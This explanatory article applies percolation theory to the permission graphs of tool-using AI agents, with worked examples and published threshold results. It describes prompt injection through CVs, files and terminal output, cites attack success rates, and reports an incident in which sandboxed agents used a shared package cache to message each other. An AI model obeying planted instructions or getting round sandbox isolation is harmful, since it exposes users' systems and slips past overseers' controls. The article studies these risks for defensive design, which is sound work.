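# Percolation thresholds in the permission graphs of tool-using AI agents

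## What a permission graph is and what a threshold would mean for it

Percolation theory is a branch of mathematics and statistical physics about networks that gain or lose links. Its best-known result concerns large networks whose links form at random. With few links, such a network consists of many small clusters. Past a certain density of links, the percolation threshold, one cluster, called the giant component, holds a fixed share of all the nodes, however large the network is. Physicists use the theory to study liquids seeping through porous material. Russo (2026) applied it to AI agents that write code in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*.

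Percolation theory may apply to AI agents because they link computer systems that used to be separate. An assistant with access to both a mailbox and a customer database creates a path between them, and each service its owner adds creates more paths. If permissions behaved like the links in the theory, at some point one more connection, no different from the earlier ones, would open most of a company's systems to each other. It is an open question whether anyone could tell in advance that this point was near.

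### Agents, tools and connectors

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. It acts through tools, which *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines as functions that an agent calls to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. A perception tool fetches data, for example by searching for concert tickets. An action tool changes something, for example by sending an email, editing a file or transferring cryptocurrency. A connector is a packaged link between an agent and an outside service, and usually contains several tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives calendars and issue trackers as typical services to connect.

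According to Stein, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the dominant open standard for such links. A service's provider, or any programmer, runs a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools. The application that hosts the agent connects to the server, and the agent can then call those tools. The MCP specification requires the host application to get the user's consent before the agent calls any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this rule, so enforcement is up to whoever builds the application.

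These links are a security problem because language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably separate the two. In a prompt injection, somebody places text in data that an agent will read, and the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness, and advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

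### A permission graph for a small office

A permission graph is a directed network that shows which agents, tools, credentials and systems can read from, write to or command which others. For example, an office might have a mailbox, a file store, a customer database, a chat service and one agent. Each is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. If the agent can read the mailbox, the arrow runs from the mailbox to the agent, because incoming mail can affect what the agent does. If the agent can write to a system, the arrow runs from the agent to that system.

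Suppose the agent may read mail but not send it, and may both read and edit files. The graph then has one arrow from the mailbox to the agent, and one in each direction between the agent and the file store. The database and the chat service are connected by an older link that involves no AI. New orders appear in a chat channel, and staff correct customer records by typing a command there. So the office has two clusters. A stranger's email can affect the agent and, through it, the files, but not the database or the chat service.

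Then somebody installs a chat connector, which contains one tool for reading messages and another for posting them. That one decision adds two arrows and joins the two clusters. Because the agent can now post in the channel, it can also type the command that edits customer records, even though nobody gave it any permission on the database.

The table counts a node's reach, meaning the other nodes that something starting there could affect by following the arrows.

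| Starting node | Before the connector | Connector may only read chat | Connector may read and post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| File store | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Customer database | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chat service | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Anthropic lets a company's administrators impose this kind of limit, allowing a connector to read from a service but not write to it. In the office, the limit would keep the stranger's email from reaching the customer records. But a message in the chat channel could still influence the agent and, through it, the files. In the other direction, a customer's details could still travel out of the database, through the chat and into the file store.

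A more complete graph would give credentials their own nodes. Claude normally inherits the permissions of the person who connected the service, but through a custom connector with a shared credential, it can reach whatever that credential can access. Two employees with seemingly separate accounts may then be connected through the shared credential.

Researchers have defined permission graphs in several ways, which suit different uses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a "source permission graph" whose nodes include users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself. A link means that one node has permission to access or influence another. For example, user A has a link to A's own calendar but not to user B's. This is enough to check whether an action is allowed, but too coarse to trace how influence spreads, because a link doesn't distinguish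 reading a calendar from writing to it, and these move influence in opposite directions.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid the problem by using separate graphs for authority and information. One records who passed authority to whom, and another records where content came from and where it can flow. An email inbox appears in both, because the agent needs authority to open it and the messages inside may carry an attacker's instructions. The arrows in the office example above show the flow of content.

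*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) draws arrows only between agents. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can message each other directly. The graph shows combinations that a review of single permissions would miss, such as an agent that cannot open a sensitive file but can approve somebody else's access to it. It omits arrows that fall below a "threshold" as too minor. A security team sets this threshold as a matter of policy, and it is unrelated to percolation.

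### Granted, workable and used links

Every arrow in the office example came from a setting that somebody had switched on. Settings record which links a company has *granted*. They are an imperfect guide to which links are *workable*, meaning that something would get across if an agent tried, and they don't show which links agents have *used*.

Anthropic's connectors show how granted, working and used links can differ. An administrator may allow Claude to edit documents, but an employee with view-only rights in the document service still cannot edit them through Claude, so the link the company granted does not work. A user can also switch a connector off in one conversation while Claude stays signed in to the service. The link still works and is available for the next conversation, but a log of that day's activity would show no use of it.

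The opposite mismatch, a link that works but was never granted, is worse for anyone trying to draw the graph. Russo describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents, running in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other, used a shared package cache as a message board. Russo's rule is to treat a connection missing from the records as unknown, not absent. A graph of granted links can therefore have too many links or too few, and a graph of used links shows only the minimum number that work. Spread depends on the workable links, and no company has a complete list of those.

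### Reach, failure propagation and common causes

Reach describes what could happen, including data leaking out and an attacker gaining control, and it doesn't require anything to break. For example, a thief could use the office's reach to get a customer record out through the chat channel and leave every system working.

In failure propagation, a fault passes from one node to the next and remains there even after its origin is repaired, which is the test Russo uses. Suppose a price list in the file store contains a wrong tax rate, and the agent copies the rate into the customer records. Correcting the price list doesn't correct the records, which can still pass the error on to invoices.

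Suppose instead that ten quotation templates look up the rate in the price list each time someone opens them. If the list is wrong, all ten are wrong until somebody corrects it. This is a common-cause failure. The error doesn't spread from one template to another, so a percolation threshold doesn't apply. The distinction matters for AI agents because, as Stein points out, many of them run on the same underlying model, and a flaw in the model turns up in every agent built on it. A thousand agents failing in the same hour may therefore look like an epidemic even if no failure spread between them.

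### Buttons and threads

ArtsJournal retells the biologist Stuart Kauffman's illustration of percolation. Ten thousand buttons lie scattered on a floor, and someone repeatedly picks two at random and ties them together with a thread. At first, almost every thread joins two loose buttons. Later, most of the buttons picked are already tied to others, so a single thread can join two whole clusters.

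The change is abrupt. In *The Giant Component*, Spencer reports a typical computer run with a million nodes. The largest cluster had 168 members after 400,000 links and 309,433 after 600,000. The threshold lies in between, at 500,000 links, or half the number of nodes. The links added around that point are no different from the others. Only one giant cluster forms, because if there were two very large clusters, one of the next few random links would probably join them.

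Ten buttons are too few to show a threshold. The largest cluster grows in a few steps, and chance determines when they occur. For this reason, NetLogo's teaching simulation *Giant Component* includes a suggestion to compare a run on 10 nodes with one on 300. The office graph has only five nodes. Its chat connector joined two clusters and doubled the reach of an email, but that is not evidence of a threshold, and anyone could have predicted it by tracing the arrows.

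Permission graphs also differ from the button-and-thread model in ways that remain however large the graph gets. Permissions have a direction and may not always hold, whereas a thread has no direction and always holds once tied. The buttons are also picked at random, whereas companies choose connectors because they want two particular systems to work together.

### What a forecast would need

If a company computes a model from its permission graph and then adds a connector, the question is whether the model's earlier result would have forecast a sudden jump in reach or in the spread of failures, far out of proportion to the links added. An explanation produced after the jump does not count, and neither does a model that predicts a jump before every new connector.

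A company that knows its whole graph and wants to know only what is reachable does not need a threshold. It can add the new arrows on paper and count again, as in the table. A percolation model would be useful where the graph is too large or too poorly recorded to trace, or where links pass on a problem only some of the time. It would work there only if the graph and the crossing probability are known, the spreading rule is correct and the network is stable.

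The graph has to include the links that work in practice, including shared credentials, old integrations like the office's chat command, and routes that agents find. A percolation model can still work with some links missing, provided they resemble the recorded ones, but links nobody knew about may well differ.

The crossing probability is the chance that a fault or attack passes along an existing link. For prompt injection, this chance probably varies by model. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 40 realistic computing tasks, with malicious instructions planted in places such as files and terminal output. Attacks succeeded between 3.2% of the time and 41.9% of the time, depending on the model. If these were crossing probabilities and each affected node had ten onward links, an affected node would affect about a third of a new node on average at the lowest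 rate, and the attack would die out. At the highest rate it would affect about four, and the attack would spread. Whether the same graph was above or below the threshold would therefore depend on which model the company used.

The success rate also depends on defences and on how it is measured. On a subset of especially successful attacks, Nguyen and colleagues cut it from 58.2% to 14.3% just by adding protective instructions to the prompt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports rates of only 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models in a public competition with 464 participants, where attacks had to stay concealed as well as work. Even a settled success rate would not quite be a crossing probability. An agent that uploads a private key has obeyed the attacker, but the attack spreads only if the agent also passes it on in a form that works on the next reader.

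The spreading rule is the condition under which one node affects another. In Russo's model, each link gets one try, and every try has the same, independent chance of success. But an attacker who can send a hundred emails gets a hundred tries, and their outcomes are not independent. In the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time, so a company that runs one model behind all its agents should expect an attack to cross either many of its links or hardly any. Failures may follow a different rule. In interdependent networks, a node stops working when the node it relies on in another network stops, even if nothing harmful has reached it.

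Finally, the network must not change much between the calculation and the event. Russo warns that an agent can respond differently to the same link after reading a message or seeing a test fail, even without retraining, so an estimate made in one setting may no longer describe that link. Users can also change the network. When Claude asks for approval to use a tool, Anthropic offers an "Always allow" button that stops further requests for that tool. Clicking it can raise a crossing probability without changing any permission in the graph.

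## Theory: how reach grows as links are added

The simplest model of a growing network is the random graph that the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied in the 1950s and 1960s. Every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, regardless of the other links. The threshold comes when the mean degree, the average number of links per node, reaches one. This is the same result as Spencer's threshold of 500,000 links among a million nodes, because each link counts toward the degree of two nodes.

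Exploring outwards from a random node shows why. If the mean degree is z, the node has z neighbours on average. Because links form independently, each neighbour has an average of z more links besides the one that led to it. The exploration therefore finds about z nodes at the first step, z² at the second and z³ at the third. When z is below one, these numbers shrink, and the cluster has 1/(1 − z) nodes on average, which is five when z is 0.8. When z is above one, the numbers can keep growing until the exploration runs into nodes it has already found, by which point it has covered a fixed share of the network.

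That share, S, follows from a short argument. A node lies outside the giant component only if none of its neighbours lies inside, and in a large random graph the chance of that is e^(−zS). So

S = 1 − e^(−zS)

The only solution is zero up to a mean degree of one. At 1.01 the giant component holds 2% of the nodes, at 1.1 it holds 18%, and at 1.2 it holds 31%. Spencer's run reached a mean degree of 1.2 at 600,000 links, and its largest cluster was close to that 31%. Growth under random linking is steep but continuous, while some other rules for adding links or spreading failures make a large cluster appear all at once.

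### Hubs

Real networks are less even than this, and a few nodes, called hubs, often have far more links than the rest. The configuration model allows for hubs by giving each node a fixed number of loose link ends and then joining the ends in random pairs. Newman, Strogatz and Watts (2001) worked out when such a network has a giant component in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*.

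Their argument is the same exploration with one correction. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a random link as a node with one. Anything that travels along links therefore tends to arrive at well-connected nodes. If a node has k links, it turns up in proportion to k, and it then offers k − 1 ways onward. Averaging over all nodes, which the angle brackets stand for, gives the mean excess degree:

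mean excess degree = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩

A large random graph has a giant component when a node reached by following a link has, on average, more than one other link. In the Erdős–Rényi graph, this average equals the mean degree, so a giant component appears once the mean degree exceeds one.

So far every link has worked every time. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, added a crossing probability. The average number of new nodes that one affected node affects, the branching ratio, is then the crossing probability times the mean excess degree. Spread can sustain itself when the branching ratio exceeds one, so the threshold is

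threshold crossing probability = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

Hubs matter because of the squared term. Two networks can both have a mean degree of four but very different thresholds. In the first, every node has four links, so a fault that arrives through one link can leave through three others, and the threshold is 1/3. In the second, 98% of the nodes have two links and 2% have 102. About half of all link ends belong to the hubs, so a random link leads to a hub about half the time. The mean excess degree is 52 and the threshold is 1/52, or about 2%. A fault that would die out in the first network could therefore spread through the second.

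Newman checked the formula on simulated networks of 100,000 nodes with very uneven degrees. In one case, the formula predicted a threshold of 0.329 and the simulations gave 0.32. A standard epidemic model, in which an infected person can meet anyone in the population, predicted 0.558.

Hubs don't always increase spread. Newman also considered the case where the crossing probability is inversely proportional to a node's number of links. An affected node then affects fewer than one other on average, however many links it has, so nothing can spread. An agent that could write to a hundred systems but sends each message to only one of them would be a harmless hub of this kind. Whether a heavily connected agent is dangerous therefore depends on how many of its connectors it uses on the same content.

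Crossing probabilities also vary from link to link. According to Newman, this makes no difference as long as they vary independently, because the network behaves as if every link had the average probability. Kenah and Robins, in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, found that this is only partly right. When some nodes stay infectious for longer than others, a node's links tend to succeed or fail together. Using the average still gives the correct threshold and the correct final size of a large outbreak, but it can give the wrong probability that one happens. For example, a hijacked agent that runs unnoticed for a week may affect everything it can write to, while one stopped after a minute may affect nothing. With the same average, more outbreaks end at the first agent, and those that get past it tend to spread from it to more agents.

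### Reading and writing

Permissions have a direction, so the formula needs another change. Each node now has k_in links coming in and k_out links going out. A randomly followed link arrives at a node in proportion to its k_in and finds k_out ways onward. In the directed version by Newman and colleagues, a giant component exists when

⟨k_in · k_out⟩ > ⟨k⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average number of incoming links per node, which equals the average number of outgoing links because every link leaves one node and enters another.

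The left side is an average of products, so it depends on whether the same nodes have many links of both kinds. Suppose the nodes in a network average two incoming and two outgoing links. If half the nodes have four incoming links and no outgoing ones, and the other half have the reverse, every product is zero and nothing travels further than one step. If half the nodes have four links each way and the others have none, the average product is eight and the branching ratio is 8/2, or four. If the two kinds of link are assigned independently, so that a quarter of the nodes have four of each, the branching ratio is two.

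This is why an agent that both reads and writes widely matters most. An agent with 20 permissions adds 100 to the left side of the condition if it reads from ten systems and writes to ten, but nothing if it reads from 20 and writes to none. The read-only limit that Anthropic offers administrators lowers this product of systems read from and systems written to.

Direction also creates a difference between the nodes that a given node can reach and the nodes that can reach it. Newman and colleagues illustrate this with others' bow-tie diagram of the web. The knot is a core in which every node can reach every other. One wing contains the nodes that can reach the core but that the core cannot reach, and the other contains the nodes that the core can reach but that cannot reach it. A public web page that an agent reads would be in the first wing, and a log that agents write to but never read would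 be in the second.

If every link works, a fault that starts at a random node becomes large only if that node is in the core or the upstream wing. The damage then covers the core and the whole downstream wing. In an undirected network, the share of nodes where a large fault can start equals the share it damages, but in a permission graph the two can differ widely. For example, if a company's agents read thousands of documents and write to a handful of databases, faults can start in many more places than they can reach.

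### Fifty agents and a thousand systems

Suppose a company has 50 agents and 1,000 systems, and gives each agent m connectors to systems picked at random. Every connector can both read and write. Consider a system that one agent has just affected. On average about 50m/1000 other agents also use it, and each of them has m − 1 connectors to other systems. The branching ratio, counted from system to system, is therefore

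(50m/1000) × (m − 1)

The ratio grows roughly with the square of the number of connectors per agent, because that number appears twice in the formula. It is 0.6 at four connectors, 1.0 at five and 1.5 at six.

The size of the largest cluster comes from the same kind of equation as before. Let v be the chance that a connector leads to a system outside the giant component. This happens if all the other agents on that system are outside too, which requires all their other connectors to lead outside:

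v = e^(−(50m/1000)(1 − v^(m−1)))

The giant component then contains a share 1 − v of the systems and 1 − v^m of the agents. The table gives the solutions for a very large company with the same proportions. The last column shows the results if an affected system has a 30% chance of passing the problem to each agent that reads it, and an affected agent always passes it on to the systems it can write to.

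| Connectors per agent | Branching ratio if every link works | Systems in the giant component | Agents in the giant component | Branching ratio if 30% of reads cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | none | none | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.0 | none | none | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 16% | 65% | 0.45 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 25% | 87% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 31% | 95% | 0.84 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 35% | 98% | 1.08 |

As connectors are added, agents join the giant component much faster than systems do. With six connectors per agent, 74% of the systems are not connected to any agent, so no agent can reach them. With eight, a third of the systems are connected to at least one agent, and nearly all of those are in the giant component.

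With eight connectors per agent, almost every agent has a path to almost every other, yet an attack that crosses 30% of reads still dies out because its branching ratio is 0.84. It needs nine connectors per agent to sustain itself. If writes also succeeded only 30% of the time, the two probabilities would multiply, lowering the ratio at eight connectors to 0.25 and raising the number needed to 16. With the prompt-injection success rates that Nguyen and colleagues measured as the crossing probabilities for reads, an attack first sustains itself at 26 connectors per agent for the most resistant model and eight for the least resistant.

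Connector permissions matter as much as the number of connectors. Suppose each agent still has eight connectors, but reads from four systems and writes to four others. An affected system now has 0.2 readers on average, each of which writes to four systems. The branching ratio falls from 2.8 to 0.8, so there is no giant component even if every link works. If half the agents only read and the other half only write, the ratio falls to zero.

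Going from five connectors per agent to six adds 50 connectors across the company, and each raises the branching ratio by only about 0.01. Near the threshold, a single random connector can still join two sizeable clusters, but the formula doesn't identify which one will, because it describes only how the average changes as connectors accumulate.

The threshold is also blurred at this scale. Martin, Rogers and Zanetti (2025), in *Percolation and localisation*, note that a percolation threshold is sharp only in an infinite network, and that large finite networks show a similar but less distinct change. In a random graph of N nodes, the blurred zone around the threshold spans about N^(−1/3) of the mean degree, and the largest cluster at the threshold has roughly N^(2/3) nodes. The width of the zone and the largest cluster's share of the nodes are both about 1% for a million nodes, and about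 27% for 50. So at five connectors each, where the table shows no giant component, the largest cluster would probably contain about a dozen of the 50 agents. Two companies with the same number of connectors could easily get different results by chance.

Clusters grow as the graph approaches the threshold, which might give some warning. In the example, the average agent is in a cluster of 1.2 agents when each agent has two connectors, 1.6 with three and 3.0 with four. A company could track this average without knowing any crossing probability. With only 50 agents, though, a rise of this size could also come by chance from a couple of connectors.

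### Teams, triangles and timing

Connectors are not assigned at random, because agents on the same team need the same systems and people who share one tool often share another. The resulting networks are clustered, meaning that they contain many triangles, in which two neighbours of a node are also linked to each other. A link that closes a triangle leads to a node that the exploration has already found, so it adds to the number of links without extending reach.

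*How clustering affects the bond percolation threshold in complex networks* (2009) finds that clustered model networks have a higher threshold than unclustered ones with the same degrees and the same correlations between neighbours. In simulations, *Double percolation phase transition in clustered complex networks* (2014) likewise finds that clustering raises the threshold, and that it makes the giant component smaller.

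A network of real AI agents has a similar shortfall in the size of its giant component. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) maps 626 agents on a messaging network that Calin's company runs. The links were mutual agreements to communicate, not permissions. The agents averaged five links each. A random graph with that mean degree would have 99% of its nodes in the giant component, but this network had 65.8%. About a tenth of the agents had no link to any other agent, which accounts for part of the gap, but almost a quarter had links and were still outside the giant component. Clustering was 47 times as high as in a random graph. Tightly knit groups are a better explanation for the 65.8% than Calin's view that the network is near its threshold, because the mean degree is five times the random-graph threshold.

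The formula can go badly wrong, as an extreme version of the 50-agent company shows. The agents are in five teams of ten, and everyone in a team has the same six connectors. Each of the 30 systems in use then has ten agents, so the formula gives a branching ratio of 9 × 5, or 45. But no links cross between teams, so the largest cluster has only ten agents and six systems. With the same number of connectors placed at random, the ratio was only 1.5 and the largest cluster was far bigger. Adding one connector from one team to another team's system would double the reach of everyone in both teams, but that connector couldn't be identified by counting the links at each node.

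The formula also assumes that a node's number of links is unrelated to its neighbours' numbers, but in many networks they are correlated. *Assortative mixing in networks* finds that hubs in social networks tend to link to other hubs, while hubs in technological networks tend to link to nodes with few links. A giant component forms more easily when hubs link to each other, though it may end up smaller because it stays among the well-connected nodes. It forms less easily when hubs link to nodes with few links. In an ordinary random network, sufficiently extreme hubs push the threshold to zero, but *Percolation on correlated networks* (2008) describes how the threshold can stay above zero if hubs rarely link to each other.

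*Nonmonotonic percolation threshold in correlated networks and hypergraphs* (2026) reports exceptions to the rule, in which the threshold doesn't move steadily in one direction as the correlation changes. Small correlations may do little harm to the accuracy of a theory based only on degrees. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) compares such a theory with simulations of spread between language-model agents, and the two still agree on networks with a correlation of −0.08. Clustered networks, however, violate the theory's assumptions.

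Finally, a path works only if its links are active in the right order. Suppose an agent has a mailbox connector in March and a database connector in April. A graph of the whole spring shows a path from the mailbox to the database, but nothing could have followed it unless the agent kept something from March. Russo avoids part of this problem by linking two code changes only if they were open at the same time. Even then, a third change can pick up a fault from the second only if the third is still open when the second merges. A graph that combines all the links from a period will usually overstate reach, and none of the formulas above includes time.

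### How well the formulas predict thresholds on real networks

If a company has a map of its whole network, it can estimate the threshold from the actual wiring instead of just the number of links per node. *Percolation on sparse networks* (Karrer, Newman and Zdeborová, 2014) shows how to do this with the non-backtracking matrix, which has a row and a column for each direction of each link. An entry is one if a walk can cross the first link and then the second without turning straight back, and zero otherwise. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the number of such walks grows at each step. It replaces the mean excess degree, so the estimated threshold is one divided by the eigenvalue. For a random network in which every node has k links, the eigenvalue is k − 1, the same as the mean excess degree.

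The estimate is exact for very large networks with few short loops. When loops create two routes to a node, the matrix counts that node twice. This overestimates growth, so the true threshold is never below the estimate. This is useful for security because a crossing probability below the estimate rules out a large outbreak under the model, although a probability above it doesn't show that one is possible.

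*Predicting percolation thresholds in networks* (Radicchi, 2014) tested the estimates on 109 real networks, including social, biological and technological networks. For each network, Radicchi simulated adding the links in random order 10,000 times. The true threshold was defined as the point where the size of the largest cluster fluctuated most. On a file-sharing network of 62,561 computers, the simulated threshold was 0.0955, compared with estimates of 0.0943 from the formula based only on degrees and 0.0871 from the non-backtracking matrix.

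The cruder formula was more accurate than the matrix estimate in about 40% of the networks, though its estimates could be too high or too low. Both formulas did well where the true threshold was low. The matrix estimate did worst where the threshold was high, as in road networks and power grids. The effect of link density seems less clear. Radicchi found no strong relation between density and accuracy, but *Assessing Percolation Threshold Based on High-Order Non-Backtracking Matrices* (2016), which covers 42 mostly small networks, reports better predictions where nodes have more links.

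Triangles can make the non-backtracking estimate of the threshold far too low. In *Beyond the locally tree-like approximation for percolation on real networks*, Radicchi and Castellano (2016) studied a network of scientists who had written papers together, which is full of triangles because a paper's co-authors are all linked to each other. When nodes, rather than links, worked with a given probability, the estimate was 0.11 and the simulated threshold was 0.63. Correcting for triangles raised the estimate to 0.44. The correction worked well on most of the 98 networks they tried, but it helped only slightly when links could fail instead of nodes, which is closer to an attack that crosses only some connectors.

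Dense groups can cause another error in the matrix's estimate, because its largest eigenvalue may describe one group and not the network around it. Martin and colleagues built a network of about 5,000 nodes with an average of four links each, and placed a core of 25 nodes with eight links each inside it. The matrix gave a threshold of 0.13, which is about where the core connects, but the rest of the network did not connect until 0.25. On a real network of physicists who had published together, the matrix gave 0.02, while the simulated threshold was 0.13. Martin and colleagues got a much closer estimate, 0.10 to 0.12, by using a smaller eigenvalue whose eigenvector extends over most of the network. They have no general rule for choosing this eigenvalue and pick it by judgement. In a company with one heavily automated team, the matrix might similarly predict a company-wide outbreak at a crossing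 probability that would only let an attack circulate within that team.

All these tests compare a formula with a simulation of the same percolation model on the same network. They measure how well the formula approximates the simulation, but not whether real faults spread the way the model assumes, which matters for permission graphs. Radicchi also ignored the direction of links and kept only the largest connected part of each network. A company with a complete enough map to compute the matrix could usually run the simulation too, and would get a better answer.

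A threshold would also have to be more informative than simpler numbers. Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026), in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, applied the theory to finding the causes of network faults. In an artificial benchmark, the threshold was close to the predicted value of one divided by the mean degree. In records of wireless traffic, well-connected evidence at first seemed to go with correct diagnoses, but connectivity no longer helped predict which diagnoses were right once they allowed for the size of each record. The equivalent check for a permission graph would be whether the threshold predicts anything that the number of connectors doesn't.

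## Theory: rules under which reach or failure jumps

In the models described so far, a single working link is enough to carry a problem from one node to the next, and the giant component grows continuously. Under other rules, the affected share of a very large network jumps from small to large at the threshold.

The rules that produce a jump share a form of feedback. Each affected node makes others easier to affect, so the branching ratio rises for a while as the damage spreads. In an ordinary epidemic, the ratio falls as the outbreak grows, because fewer unaffected nodes remain.

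### Steps that need two permissions

Some actions need two permissions at once. Suppose a payroll account requires a password saved in the office's file store and a one-time code sent by email. An agent can log in if it can read both the files and the email, but not if it can read only one of them. The arrows of a permission graph can't express this, because each arrow grants access independently of the others.

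*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) defines a capability hypergraph, which can represent rules that require several capabilities at once. Its nodes are capabilities, such as having a password or being able to open an account. Each rule requires one set of capabilities and provides another, and it takes effect only when all the required ones are present. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the closure of the starting set, which is the counterpart of reach. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proved that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither could reach it alone. In the payroll example, one agent might have the password and the other the code, and reviewing each agent separately would miss the danger.

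If the rules are random, the size of the closure follows from an argument like the one for the giant component. Let s be the share of capabilities that an agent holds at the start and x the share that it ends up with. Each capability has c rules that provide it, on average, and each rule requires two other capabilities picked at random. A rule therefore works with a chance of x². A capability stays out of reach only if the agent didn't start with it and none of its rules works, so

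x = 1 − (1 − s)e^(−cx²)

If each rule required only one capability, the exponent would be −cx. When the equation has several solutions, the agent stops at the smallest. The table compares the two kinds of rule for an agent that starts with 5% of all capabilities.

| Rules per capability (c) | Final share if rules require one capability | Final share if rules require two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 5.3% |
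| 2 | 81% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 94% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 98% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 8.0% |
| 5.4 | 99.6% | 9.8% |
| 5.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

At 5.41 rules per capability, the agent's share of the capabilities jumps from 10.3% to 99.6%. In a company with 1,000 capabilities, the first 5,000 rules would add about 30 capabilities to the agent's initial 50, and the next 500 rules would add more than 900.

The branching ratio explains the difference. A new capability is a requirement of 2c rules, on average. Each of these rules yields another new capability only if the agent already has the other requirement (probability x) and lacks the result (probability 1 − x). The ratio is therefore 2cx(1 − x). It is 0.73 at five rules per capability and reaches one at the jump. Beyond that point, every gain raises x and therefore the ratio, which is 2.3 by the time the agent has 30% of all capabilities. With one-capability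 rules, the ratio is c(1 − x), which falls as reach grows.

*A Continuous-Discontinuous Second-Order Transition in the Satisfiability of Random Horn-SAT Formulas*, by Moore, Istrate and colleagues, proves that this jump occurs in random Horn formulas, which are essentially lists of statements such as "if A and B are true, then C is true". A few facts are true from the start, and a simple algorithm derives others one at a time. The paper tracks the algorithm with differential equations and proves that, as the formula grows, the share of derived facts approaches the smallest solution of the equation above. The jump requires more than two rules per capability and a starting share below 17.6%, so the reach of an attacker who already holds a fifth of a company's capabilities would grow smoothly.

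Darling and Norris (2005), in *Structure of large random hypergraphs*, proved a similar result for groups of any size, where a node becomes reachable once all the other members of one of its groups are reachable. In one of their examples, where most groups have six or seven members, the process reaches about 2% of the nodes with 1,185 groups per node and nearly all of them with 1,200. At the critical value where such a jump occurs, the process can end at either the small or the large result, each with probability one half, however large the network is.

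Random rules probably don't describe a company well, though, because real rules tend to require the same few things. Suppose every rule requires a login from the company's identity provider, the service that signs users in to other systems, plus one other capability. An agent without the login stays at 5% of capabilities. For an agent with it, each rule has only one remaining requirement, and at five rules per capability the agent reaches 99%. The difference comes from one permission, which an administrator could identify by reading the rules but not by counting them.

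Reach jumps only if few rules require just one capability. Moore and colleagues proved an equation that covers mixtures of one- and two-capability rules. If an agent starts with 5% of capabilities and there are 0.5 one-capability rules per capability, reach jumps from 21% to 80% at 1.8 two-capability rules per capability. With more than about 0.63 one-capability rules per capability, there is no jump. Spera finds joint requirements in 42.6% of recorded tasks that use several tools, but a task that combines the output of two tools doesn't necessarily give the agent a new capability. Where agents can already read and write widely, single-permission steps are probably common enough to make reach grow early and smoothly.

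### Two networks that rely on each other

Failures can also jump when two networks depend on each other. Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models such a pair as two random networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node in A depends on one node in B, and that node depends on it. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network. The second condition is there because a power station is no use once it loses its connection to the grid.

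Suppose both networks have a mean degree of four and an accident destroys 40% of A. The cascade then goes as follows.

1. The remaining 60% of A's nodes have lost many of their neighbours, and their mean degree is now 2.4. Only 88% of them are still in a giant component, so 53% of A's nodes work.
2. In B, only the partners of those nodes can work. B has different links from A, so the cluster that held together in A is a random selection of nodes in B. The mean degree there is 2.1, and the giant component holds 82% of the selection, or 43% of all nodes.
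3. A loses the partners of the nodes that B has just lost. This breaks off more of its nodes and leaves 39%.

The same two steps repeat until nothing more fails. The table shows the share of nodes still working after selected rounds, for this accident and for a slightly smaller one that destroys 35% of A.

| Round | 40% destroyed | 35% destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 59% |
| 2 | 43% | 51% |
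| 3 | 39% | 48% |
| 5 | 34% | 47% |
| 8 | 30% | 46% |
| 11 | 25% | 46% |
| 13 | 18% | 46% |
| 14 | 11% | 46% |
| 15 | 0% | 46% |

In the larger accident, the losses per round shrink until the eighth round, when only 1.4% of the nodes fail and an operator watching the decline would think the cascade was dying out. The losses then grow again, and seven rounds later every node has failed.

Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, found the threshold without following the cascade. Let z be the mean degree among the nodes that survive the accident, and S the share of those survivors that still work at the end. A node is among them if it has at least one working neighbour in A and at least one in B. Each of these has a chance of 1 − e^(−zS), so

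S = (1 − e^(−zS))²

Now let y = zS, the average number of working neighbours that a node has in each network. The equation becomes

z = y / (1 − e^(−y))²

The equation for a single network has no square, and its right-hand side falls towards one as y shrinks to zero, so a mean degree just above one can support a very small giant component. With the square, the right-hand side becomes very large both when y is close to zero and when y is large. Its lowest value is 2.4554, at y = 1.2564. No working cluster can exist if the survivors' mean degree is below 2.4554, and the smallest possible cluster contains 1.2564/2.4554, or 51%, of the survivors.

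If the original mean degree is four and a share p of nodes survives the accident, the survivors have a mean degree of 4p. The interdependent pair therefore collapses when p falls to 2.4554/4, or 0.61, and the working share of all the original nodes drops from 31% to zero. A single network with the same original mean degree would keep a giant component until p fell to 0.25.

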